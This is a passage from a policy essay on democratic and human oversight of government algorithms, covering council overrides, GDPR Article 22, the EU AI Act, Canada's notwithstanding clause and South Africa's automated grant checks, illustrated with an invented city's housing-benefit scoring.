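Huq is right that a human decision can be worth very little. The cook's first caseworker was human, and he let the flag stand. A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada shows how small the human role can become. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would draft each ruling and cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee could sign the draft or revise it, but the department would investigate every revision. These investigations may help correct the tool, but they also make it easier to sign a draft than to revise it.

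But a better machine would have helped the cook only if its designers had known about unpaid summers, and the city learned about them from her appeal. Her case supports a right to challenge a decision more than a right to opt out of the algorithm. Huq himself would not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgments, or for those where there is nothing suitable to predict.

### Contestability and equal control

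Suppose the benefits department has an excellent algorithm and kind staff, but nobody outside it can question or change what it does. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the cook is unfree even if she always gets her money, because other people can interfere in her life and she has no check on them. On his account, a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally and can contest its decisions.

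Lazar applies similar concerns about freedom and equality to AI. He argues that, with rare exceptions, people exercise power legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf they act. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* adds that algorithmic decisions can give citizens less say by bypassing public deliberation. Explanation alone may not be enough. *Beyond transparency* argues that it can leave citizens dependent on the experts and officials who provide it.

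This argument holds even if the algorithm is always more accurate than people, which makes it the strongest argument for democratic override. It also means that the council must be able to suspend the algorithm, even if it never does, so the city has to keep enough trained staff to process applications without it. Otherwise the council would have to stop all housing benefit to switch off the algorithm, and would have little real control.

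Officials can also act as a check. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and resist one another, and that algorithms could remove this friction. Colorado's eligibility workers created some of this friction when they worked around faulty code. But officials can also obstruct a lawful reform they dislike, so friction protects citizens only if someone can see where it occurs.

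A majority can use equal control against a minority. Most voters in the city will never apply for housing benefit, and they could vote to investigate every applicant. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* would limit this power by holding that citizens should not have to accept outputs that rest on standards they could reasonably reject. But people will disagree about what is reasonable, and individuals need a way to pursue that disagreement other than voting in the next election.

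### Dividing authority by question

One compromise is to divide the questions between institutions, relying on the algorithm's accuracy for questions that have correct answers and keeping choices about values under public control.

| Question | Who settles it | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and how bad is each kind of mistake? | Elected body | The council sets the ratio of 2 to 1 |
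| How likely is an application to need investigation? | Algorithm and experts | The program scores it, and analysts check the error rates |
| Does this case contain something the rule missed? | Officials | A caseworker or hearing officer reads the letter |
| Does the rule or the decision violate anyone's rights? | Courts | A judge hears a challenge |

The US Supreme Court has recently been redrawing some of these boundaries. Caputo describes how it has taken back the power to interpret statutes from agencies, required Congress to authorise major policies clearly, and, in June 2026, given the president more control over agency heads. He thinks these changes make it easier to see who is responsible but weaken the government's expertise.

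Facts and values can't be kept separate once someone chooses what the algorithm should predict. The city's program looks for hidden income and serious mistakes, so somebody had to decide which mistakes are serious. A program that predicted the amount of money lost would concentrate on the largest overpayments. One that predicted errors in either direction would also find applicants who were due more than they asked for. All three programs could be accurate, but they would send investigators to different people.

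Designers often choose a target that the records already contain. In criminal justice that may be arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention through COMPAS, a power that had belonged to the state. The council could vote on the target as well as the ratio, but it would need experts to explain the options, and the experts' choice of options would shape the vote. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) would involve the public earlier, through hearings and citizens' assemblies that draft the principles for training AI systems. Even with broad principles, someone would still have to decide what counts as a serious mistake on a benefit form.

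A council's aims also depend on facts. It might choose a ratio of 2 to 1 in the abstract, then change its mind on learning that 60% of the flags are wrong. So it needs to see the error rates before it settles the ratio, and reconsider the ratio when they change. Retraining the program can change who gets flagged without any vote, so Caputo wants the law to specify when a software update counts as a change in the rule.

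Exceptions can turn into rules too. If caseworkers clear every flag on a school employee, they have in effect rewritten the points table. That would help the cook, but caseworkers could just as easily favour applicants from their own neighbourhood. The council can tell which is happening only if it sees the pattern of overrides, and it can then adopt the exception or forbid it.

Courts face a similar difficulty over the limits of their authority. A judge who rules that too many innocent applicants face investigation has decided how much harm to them is acceptable, and the council may regard that decision as its own to make. Caputo suggests that judges should defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Judges would then not have to redo the technical work, but someone would still have to decide how much error the standards allow.

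Someone must also decide what kind of question a dispute raises. The department will be tempted to call the choice of target technical, while the council may call it policy, and whoever settles that disagreement has a good deal of power over the rest. The council has a strong claim to this power, subject to the courts on matters of rights. Councils will sometimes overrule good technical work, as Flint did with its pipes, but they do so in public, where voters can object, while a policy choice inside a program can go unnoticed for years.

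## Objections to democratic override and the replies

A council that can change a decision rule may make it worse. Its members may misread an audit or give in to public anger shortly before an election. Several objections to democratic override are older than computers, because people have long argued about which decisions politicians should leave alone.

### The public knows too little

The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which Estlund opposed. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that people have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He cites surveys showing how little many American voters know about politics, and he compares many of the better-informed ones to football hooligans because they look only for evidence that favours their own side. One of his proposals is nearly the reverse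 of a democratic override: a council of citizens who have passed a demanding test and can veto laws but not make them. Few voters in the invented city could explain what a false positive is, so a follower of Brennan would ask why the politicians they elect should overrule a program that analysts have tested.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large group can decide well even if few of its members are experts. She draws partly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether a new points table would flag fewer innocent people than the old one. If each has a 55% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. So the theorem supports Landemore only when voters do better than a coin toss and,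 unlike Brennan's hooligans, don't all make the same mistakes.

Landemore relies more on diversity. People with different experience notice different things, so a mixed group may solve a problem that a group of similar experts cannot. The city's analysts didn't know that school cooks go unpaid in the summer, and being better at statistics would not have helped them find out. This is a good reason to expect the public to spot what a rule gets wrong, but not to expect a vote to estimate an error rate accurately.

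Some of the council's choices, such as the ratio of 2 to 1, don't depend on expertise. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, note that no established science determines which goal a government should optimise. Brennan's objection is much stronger when a council overrules a finding of fact, for example when an audit finds nothing unusual in a neighbourhood but the council tightens checks there anyway because it believes the area is full of cheats.

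### Like cases should get like treatment

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that when professionals reach different judgments on the same facts, the result is unfair as well as inaccurate. The Harris County magistrates, for example, often ruled differently on similar cases. A fixed program gives the same facts the same score every time, but if politicians can override it, the outcome may depend on whom an applicant knows.

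The objection that overrides treat people unequally is hard to answer when the override applies to a single case. A councillor who phones the benefits office on behalf of a friend gets him something that applicants who don't know a councillor cannot have. The same worry arises when the organisations that allocate kidneys in the United States skip patients on the waiting list.

The objection assumes that cases with the same score are alike. The cook scored 60 points, and so would someone who had moved house and was hiding a second job. Treating them identically is consistent only with respect to the recorded facts. A rule-level override can correct this without favouring anyone, because the new rule applies to every later applicant.

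Changing a rule does treat people differently over time, since someone who applied in March faced the old rule and someone who applied in April faces the new one. Every change in the law does that, and most people accept it. A more serious problem is that a council can write a rule in general terms that applies to only a handful of people, such as one that gives 20 extra points for living on one street.

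### Majorities will turn on unpopular minorities

Suppose an audit finds that recent immigrants hide income no more often than anyone else, and the program therefore flags few of them. The council could still win votes by adding 30 points to the score of everyone born abroad.

The objection to democratic override draws on an older argument made by defenders of constitutional courts. In *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, a study for Canada's Library of Parliament, Brosseau and Dodsworth (2024) report the view that constitutional protection matters most when the majority is content to see a minority lose its rights. They quote Senator Eugene Forsey, who called Canada's legislative override a "dagger pointed at the heart of our fundamental freedoms".

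The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that courts should not have the power to strike down legislation. When they strike down a law, a few unelected judges settle by majority vote a question on which millions of citizens disagree. He also sees no reason to think this protects rights better, because precedent and the wording of texts distract judges. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty for murder, all by ordinary legislation. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

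Waldron warns against assuming that the people who lose a vote are the people whose rights are at stake, since many citizens vote for the rights of others. But he limits his argument to societies where democratic institutions work and where most people take rights seriously, even though they disagree about what those rights are. A city where candidates campaign against immigrants may not meet the second condition.

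*In Defense of Judicial Review* contends that opponents of the courts also have to show that the loss of democratic legitimacy outweighs any gain in results. Defenders of courts add that wrongly restricting a right and wrongly protecting one are not equally bad. If wrongly restricting a right does more harm, it makes sense to let either a court or a legislature block the restriction.

For most algorithms, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Waldron objects to judicial review of laws passed by an elected legislature. He notes that almost everyone accepts that courts may require officials to act within the law. A benefits department's points table is an official's decision, and most city councils have only the powers that a higher legislature gives them. A judge could therefore strike out the 30 points for foreign birth without violating Waldron's principle. The case is harder if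 a national parliament writes those points into a statute. The objection then stands unless the constitution gives someone the power to stop it.

### Some rules work only if nobody can change them

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified a problem that affects even a wise and well-meaning government. They give the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan in advance stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

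The invented city could face the same problem. It promises that claimants who report their own mistakes will repay the money but face no penalty. Suppose 100 people would come forward and each would repay $1,000. Once they have confessed, the council can raise another $20,000 by breaking its promise and charging each a $200 penalty. If claimants expect that, none will confess and the city will lose the $100,000 in repayments, so the council would be better off if it could not break its promise.

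Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to monetary policy, financial regulation and taxes. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to allow more of it to boost employment temporarily. Workers and firms learn to expect this, so prices rise and the boost disappears. Many countries have responded by making their central banks independent. By this analogy, the council should hand the fraud rule to an independent body and not intervene.

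The argument applies only to rules that work by shaping what people expect. People do not make plans around the city's practice of multiplying one month's pay by twelve, so correcting that error breaks no useful promise. The argument does apply to deterrence, because if claimants learn that the council suspends fraud checks before every election, some will hide income then. Election pressure can affect even courts, since some elected American judges sentence more harshly as a vote approaches.

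Independent central banks are also a weaker precedent for excluding the public from decisions than they appear. In most countries a legislature wrote the bank's mandate and can rewrite it, though not quickly. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that the public could see when a government departed from them, and procedures that made changes slow except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. Their proposal supports a slow override, especially for promises that people have already acted on, such as the amnesty or a place on a housing waiting list.

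### Organised groups will capture it

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. In the city, a dozen big landlords receive much of the housing benefit as rent, and an investigation interrupts their income. They could easily form an association and press the council to suspend the algorithm. The suspension would cost taxpayers a few dollars each, and they may never hear about it.

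AI may make this worse. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, fears that interest groups with the technical means to spread targeted misinformation could decide elections in place of the people.

But a city without an override has organised groups too. The company that sells the software wants to keep its contract, and the department that bought it does not want to admit a mistake. The claimants the software wrongly flags are scattered and mostly poor, the kind of group Olson expected to stay silent. Removing the council's power to override would leave the company and the department with fewer people to persuade.

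Organised pressure sometimes protects people from an override. When Canadian politicians agreed on a legislative override in 1981, the draft would have let legislatures set aside the equality of men and women. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, describes how feminist organisations successfully lobbied to remove that power from the draft.

Even so, Olson's imbalance remains. After parents protested, school officials in Boston dropped a timetable that an algorithm had designed. A council facing a protest like that cannot easily tell whether the protesters speak for the residents who stayed at home. Before it votes, it could survey a random sample of residents, which costs money but is much harder to pack than a public meeting.

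### There are too many decisions, and they come too fast

The city handles about 40 applications each working day, but its council may meet only once a month. National systems handle millions of cases. Panagopoulou finds it hard to imagine managing complex modern societies without algorithms, and Pournaras and colleagues say parliaments and regulators are struggling to keep up with technology that advances faster than the law.

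The council reviews the city's single rule for housing benefit, not individual decisions, so the number of decisions does not by itself rule out democratic review. An auditor can check the rule by drawing a random sample of flags. With a sample of 400, the auditor can estimate the share of wrong flags to within about five percentage points, and the estimate is almost as precise for a country with ten million flags as for a city with ten thousand. The work of checking a rule therefore grows much more slowly than the number of decisions.

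Speed is a bigger problem for democratic override than volume. If the department retrains its program every week, the council cannot vote on each version, but it can set limits in advance, such as on the share of wrong flags, and let the department make changes within them. A random sample of 400 cases may contain only three or four term-time workers, too few to reveal the problem affecting them. A faulty rule also does its damage before anyone meets to discuss it, as happened in Colorado.

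### Everyone can blame someone else

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, Boehmer (2024) warns that decision-makers can deflect responsibility onto systems that nobody understands. An override gives builders and officials another excuse. When the cook asks why the city stopped her payment, the software company can tell her the council could have changed the rule. The council can say it trusted the company's tests, and the caseworker can say he followed the score.

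This works only if people wrongly accept that whoever has the power to intervene is to blame even when they lacked the information to use it. The company is responsible for faults it knew about or should have found by testing. The department is responsible for passing on what its auditors discover. The council is responsible for leaving the rule as it is once it has a report showing that term-time workers keep winning their appeals. The city's log can be used to tell these failures apart.

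Dividing responsibility this way may still fail politically. Councillors who never ask for an audit can truthfully say they didn't know about any problems, so giving them an override can reward them for not looking. An unused override also looks like approval. The company that supplies the algorithm can advertise that an elected council oversees it, even if the council has not discussed it in four years.

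### Canada's notwithstanding clause

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, allows courts to strike down laws that violate it. Section 33, the notwithstanding clause, allows Parliament or a provincial legislature to keep such a law in force anyway. Overriding the effect of constitutional rights is different from overriding a points table, as the city's council does, but the clause offers more than forty years of evidence about how elected bodies use a limited power of this kind.

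According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33*, a legislature that overrides Charter rights must expressly declare in an Act that the law operates despite particular sections of the Charter. The declaration can cover fundamental freedoms, legal rights and equality rights, but not the right to vote, the right to move between provinces or language rights. It expires after at most five years, and the legislature can re-enact it any number of times, for up to five years each time. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a declaration cannot apply retroactively, and that the legislature need not justify its decision or say which parts of the law might violate which rights.

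Brosseau and Dodsworth recount that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed in November 1981 to let legislatures override fundamental freedoms, on the condition that each override lapse after five years. Canadian legislatures normally sit for no longer than that, so voters get an election before any renewal.

Quebec has tested this design more than any other province. Its government had opposed the constitutional deal, and between 1982 and 1985 it put the clause into every new law as a protest. The province also applied the clause to all its older laws, but let that override lapse. In 1988 it used the clause to keep a ban on English on outdoor commercial signs after the Supreme Court ruled against such bans. When the five years ran out in 1993, the province lifted the ban and required only that French be "markedly predominant". In 2019 it used the clause for Bill 21, which forbids certain public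 employees, including teachers, to wear religious symbols at work. The party that passed Bill 21 won the next election and renewed the override in 2024.

The expiry date forces another vote, but it does not protect a minority if most voters support how it is treated. The other political safeguards look weaker still. Many of the politicians who negotiated the clause expected legislatures to use it rarely, because using it would be embarrassing. They were largely right for three decades, but use rose sharply from 2018. Koshan (2026), in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, counts four invocations by Alberta in a single month of late 2025, through two statutes, one of which ordered striking teachers back to work. About half of the bills that have used the clause since 2018 passed with little debate, typically in under a month. Public pressure has sometimes worked. Ontario, for example,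 repealed a 2022 law against a strike by education workers soon after passing it.

The limit on which rights a legislature can override has had more effect. Ontario used the clause in 2021 to protect restrictions on political advertising. The province's Court of Appeal struck down the restrictions in 2023 because they violated the right to vote, which the clause cannot override.

In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on Bill 21 in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the notwithstanding clause validly. All seven rejected the bill's ban on face coverings for members of the legislature, again because of democratic rights. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs neither a prior court ruling nor a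 substantive justification to use the clause. The judges also voted 4 to 3 against the argument that sex equality limits the clause, so the words that feminist groups had fought to remove in 1981 mattered less than the groups had hoped.

The case also raised a milder form of court review, in which judges declare that a law violates rights but leave it in force. Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that four of the seven judges thought courts may do this. One of them, Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, argued that such declarations tell citizens how their representatives have used the override, which could help them decide how to vote. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the point is settled, because only three judges would have made a declaration and the court recorded them as dissenting in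 part. Nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan case on the same question in March 2027.

### Limits a council could put on its own power

Canada adopted only some of the usual limits on an override. The table lists the usual limits beside the objections they help to answer.

| Limit | Objections it helps to meet | Main cost | In the notwithstanding clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council changes rules, never single cases | Unequal treatment, volume | It cannot rescue someone like the cook, so appeals have to work | Largely: the override must be in an Act, though an Act can target one dispute |
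| Changes affect only the future | Unequal treatment, broken promises | People already harmed need a separate remedy | Yes |
| The council publishes its reasons and evidence | Ignorance, capture, blame | It takes time, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones | No |
| Changes need a delay or a supermajority | Broken promises, sudden pressure | Bad rules last longer | No |
| The override or the rule expires | Blame, capture | Repeated work, and renewal can become a formality | Yes, after five years |
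| Courts can review it for violations of rights | Unpopular minorities | Lawsuits are slow, and judges may end up making policy | Only partly |

The rule limiting an override to future cases needs an exception. If the city stops multiplying one month's pay by twelve, it should also reopen the cases of people harmed by that error. Repaying them breaks no promise to anyone else. The limit exists to prevent changes such as a council raising penalties for past mistakes.

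Suppose the same error causes 60 of the city's 600 wrong flags each year. A six-month delay before the council's correction takes effect would put about 30 more innocent people under investigation. An emergency power should therefore allow the council to switch off part of a rule at once. At the council's ratio of 2 to 1, the whole system gains the city 200 units a year, so suspending all of it for 60 days would lose about 33 units. Turning off only the faulty calculation for the same period would spare about 10 people, a gain of 10 units. This is possible only if the software has parts that can be switched off separately. The emergency suspension could lapse after 60 days unless the council confirms it by the slower procedure.

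A supermajority requirement makes it harder for a temporary majority to attack a minority or break a promise, but it also protects whatever rule is already in place. If a council of 15 needed a two-thirds vote, six members could keep a faulty points table in force. The danger is greatest when the department adopted the table without a vote. Israel has a milder requirement for overriding the freedom to choose an occupation. A majority of all members of parliament, including those who are absent, must approve the override, and it expires after four years.

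The council also has to choose what expires. If only its override expires, as in Canada, the old rule returns when nobody acts. The city would start multiplying the cook's pay by twelve again if a committee forgot to put the renewal on its agenda. If the algorithm's authorisation expires too, the council must vote to keep using it, so councillors can no longer present their inaction as someone else's decision. This second option addresses the problem of blame better, provided the department can still process applications if the vote fails.

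Publishing reasons takes less effort than the other limits and helps with more of the objections. A council that tightens checks on a neighbourhood would have to print the audit figures next to its explanation, so a local journalist could see if the two don't match. Anyone challenging the change in court would also have a document to start from. The council may still give a respectable reason for an ugly decision, and publishing some details of a fraud rule would help people evade it. Publication cannot stop a majority that openly wants to treat a minority badly, so a city that gives its council an override also needs courts that can strike down decisions made with it.

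## What the law says about human review

Most laws on automated decisions aim only to involve a person in individual cases, and give elected bodies no power over the decision rule. The laws differ on which cases need a person, how much that person must do, and when.

### Europe's rule and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping the school cook's housing benefit would have such an effect. Such a decision is lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on such a law. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can still ask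 for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a caseworker reads the cook's file and makes up his own mind, the Article doesn't apply, even though a program chose the file for him.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank couldn't explain the score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys its scores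 from a supplier. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens in an office like the invented city's, where caseworkers overturn 30% of flags.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a looser version. However, *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that version.

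### Britain, Canada and the AI Act

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells those people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful.

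On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, and it did not change the rules for a benefits office.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two highest, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse. The directive also covers software that only assists an official, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. Its weak point is that departments fill in the questionnaire themselves.

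The EU's AI Act starts with the design instead. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except under a special rule for some biometric identification. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The city's points table would probably still fall outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover programs that simply carry out rules written by people, but a model trained on past applications would be covered.

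These duties were due to start in August 2026. The law that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The European Union did not change the wording of Article 14, but the Commission may now limit how the article applies to AI in products that other safety laws already cover equally well.

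| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions with no real human involvement | Take part in the decision, unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Step in on request; stricter limits protect sensitive data | February 2026 |
| Canada's directive | Federal systems that make or assist decisions | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | April 2020, for new systems |
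| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI | Be able to understand, overrule and stop the system | December 2027, or August 2028 in products |

Several of these laws also give people some right to an explanation.

### What makes involvement meaningful

European regulators have long held that a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the fullest attempt to say what does. It begins with information the algorithm lacks. An algorithm may treat a misplaced comma as a sign of fraud, or a blank address as suspicious when the person lives at a protected address. If a reviewer has no room to consider such facts, the review may add nothing, and the decision could still count as solely automated.

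The reviewer also needs time, training, support and the power to disagree. The authority gives the examples of an insurer's agent who tells reviewers not to decide in the customer's favour too often, and a recruiter who thinks a candidate lacks leadership but doubts her own judgement because an algorithm has scored the candidate's letter 9. The recruiter is free to disagree with the score, but she would find it hard to defend doing so on a hunch.

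The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stresses that its list is not a checklist, so an office can't satisfy it by spending a fixed number of minutes on each file. The cook's first caseworker had her letter and the power to clear the flag, but he was too busy to use either. He might give one applicant a meaningful review on Monday and another a token one on Friday, and the log would not show the difference because it would list his name for both.

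The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sets a higher standard in its 2025 paper on oversight, though it disclaims any legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation presume that the system is deciding and supervise it accordingly.

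Caseworkers who clear flags at random could meet most of the Dutch conditions if they had enough time, information and authority. They would still fail the EDPS's test, because at the council's ratio of 2 to 1 they make the results worse. The EDPS's test is the better one, but a court would struggle to apply it. A judge can find out whether a reviewer had the file and ten minutes to read it, but because of selective outcomes, it takes a study to find out whether her overrides helped.

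### A reviewer as a way out

When a law applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone or nearly alone, an agency has a reason to cite human involvement. The US Department of Homeland Security has done so under an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

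Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the department for keeping several immigration enforcement tools out of this category, although the memo presumes they belong in it. The department says it doesn't rely fully on their output. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, gives the example of surveillance towers on the border. Software in the towers detects moving objects, identifies those likely to be people and alerts agents. The department says the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

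The department has a point, because an agent who arrives still decides whether to stop anyone, and a simple motion sensor would also send agents to particular places. But the memo's phrase is "a principal basis", not "the only basis", so the towers' output could still be a principal basis even if a human makes a later decision. Agents also can't review what the towers ignore, just as the city's caseworkers can't find errors in the 9,000 files they never open.

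Froude goes too far in suggesting that nobody who has seen an AI's output can act independently of it. By that standard, almost any software an official consults would be high-impact. The department could more usefully count how often agents go out without an alert or ignore one.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion. The other seven call for meaningful human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

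Green found two flaws in the policies. The first is that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. Much of that evidence comes from experiments, but Green also cites police in London, who judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, and Angelova and colleagues found a skilled minority of bail judges. The evidence is a good reason not to assume that reviewers are skilled, but it doesn't show that they are useless everywhere.

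The other flaw is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular, since a score that never changes a sentence has no use. His criticism is a little unfair to the court, because a score can be one factor among several. But the ruling gives judges no way to measure whether they have given the score too much weight.

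Green's example of misplaced blame is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### Approval before adoption

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, an agency would publish a report on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm performs in tests. The agency could rely mainly on a reliable algorithm when a decision needs little discretion, but could not use an unreliable one when a decision needs a lot. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped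 them.

If the plan includes a human supervisor, the agency would have to show that the supervision works. Green suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring once the system is running. The agency could start using the system only after the public or a democratically accountable body had reviewed and approved its report. For local government, his model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a version of notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a plan and responds to the public's comments. This is a weaker check because the agency still makes the final choice.

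The strongest objection to Green's scheme is that it tests the algorithm but not the existing practice. Suppose the invented city currently picks 1,000 applications a year at random to investigate, and about 60 of them need it. At the council's ratio of 2 to 1, that practice leaves the city 820 units worse off each year than investigating nobody, while the algorithm would leave it 200 units better off. If experiments and hearings delayed the algorithm by a year, the city would therefore be 1,020 units worse off, and 340 more innocent people would be investigated.

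The evidence Green wants is also hard to collect in advance. Laboratory volunteers have no backlog of files and may never have met anyone whose pay stops in the summer, so the city can best learn whether its caseworkers clear the right flags by giving them real files. A council's vote can falsely reassure people, as a human reviewer can, especially if the councillors skim the report.

These are good reasons to allow a trial, but not to skip the vote. The council could approve the algorithm for one year, have the city assign files to caseworkers at random, and let the permission lapse unless the results justify renewing it. Green's stricter order, which requires proof first, makes more sense when an error could put someone in jail or take a child from a family.

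### South Africa's grant without a reviewer

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month, about $23, to roughly eight million people with little or no income. The regulations required people to apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, checks their names against government databases and looks at their bank accounts every month. Anyone who receives more than 624 rand in a month can lose the grant, even if the money was a loan or belonged to somebody else. The regulations also barred applicants from submitting new evidence, such as a letter, on appeal.

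In January 2025, a High Court judge in Pretoria found the database and bank checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. Judge Twala called the bank check, "which is fully automated", unfair and unreasonable, and held that it violated the rights to equality and social security. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, to count only regular payments as income and to allow new evidence on appeal. He also ordered it to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold.

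Twala did not order a human decision in every case, and he criticised the regulations for leaving officials "unfettered discretion" when the two checks disagreed. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley takes the case to mean that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) put more weight on human review in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*. They think the checks will keep misreading informal livelihoods without it.

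The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the challengers' claims that the databases wrongly exclude 33% of people and that 99% of appeals fail. The failure rate alone doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. It is also weak evidence that they were right, because an appeal that considers only the original data will usually produce the original answer.

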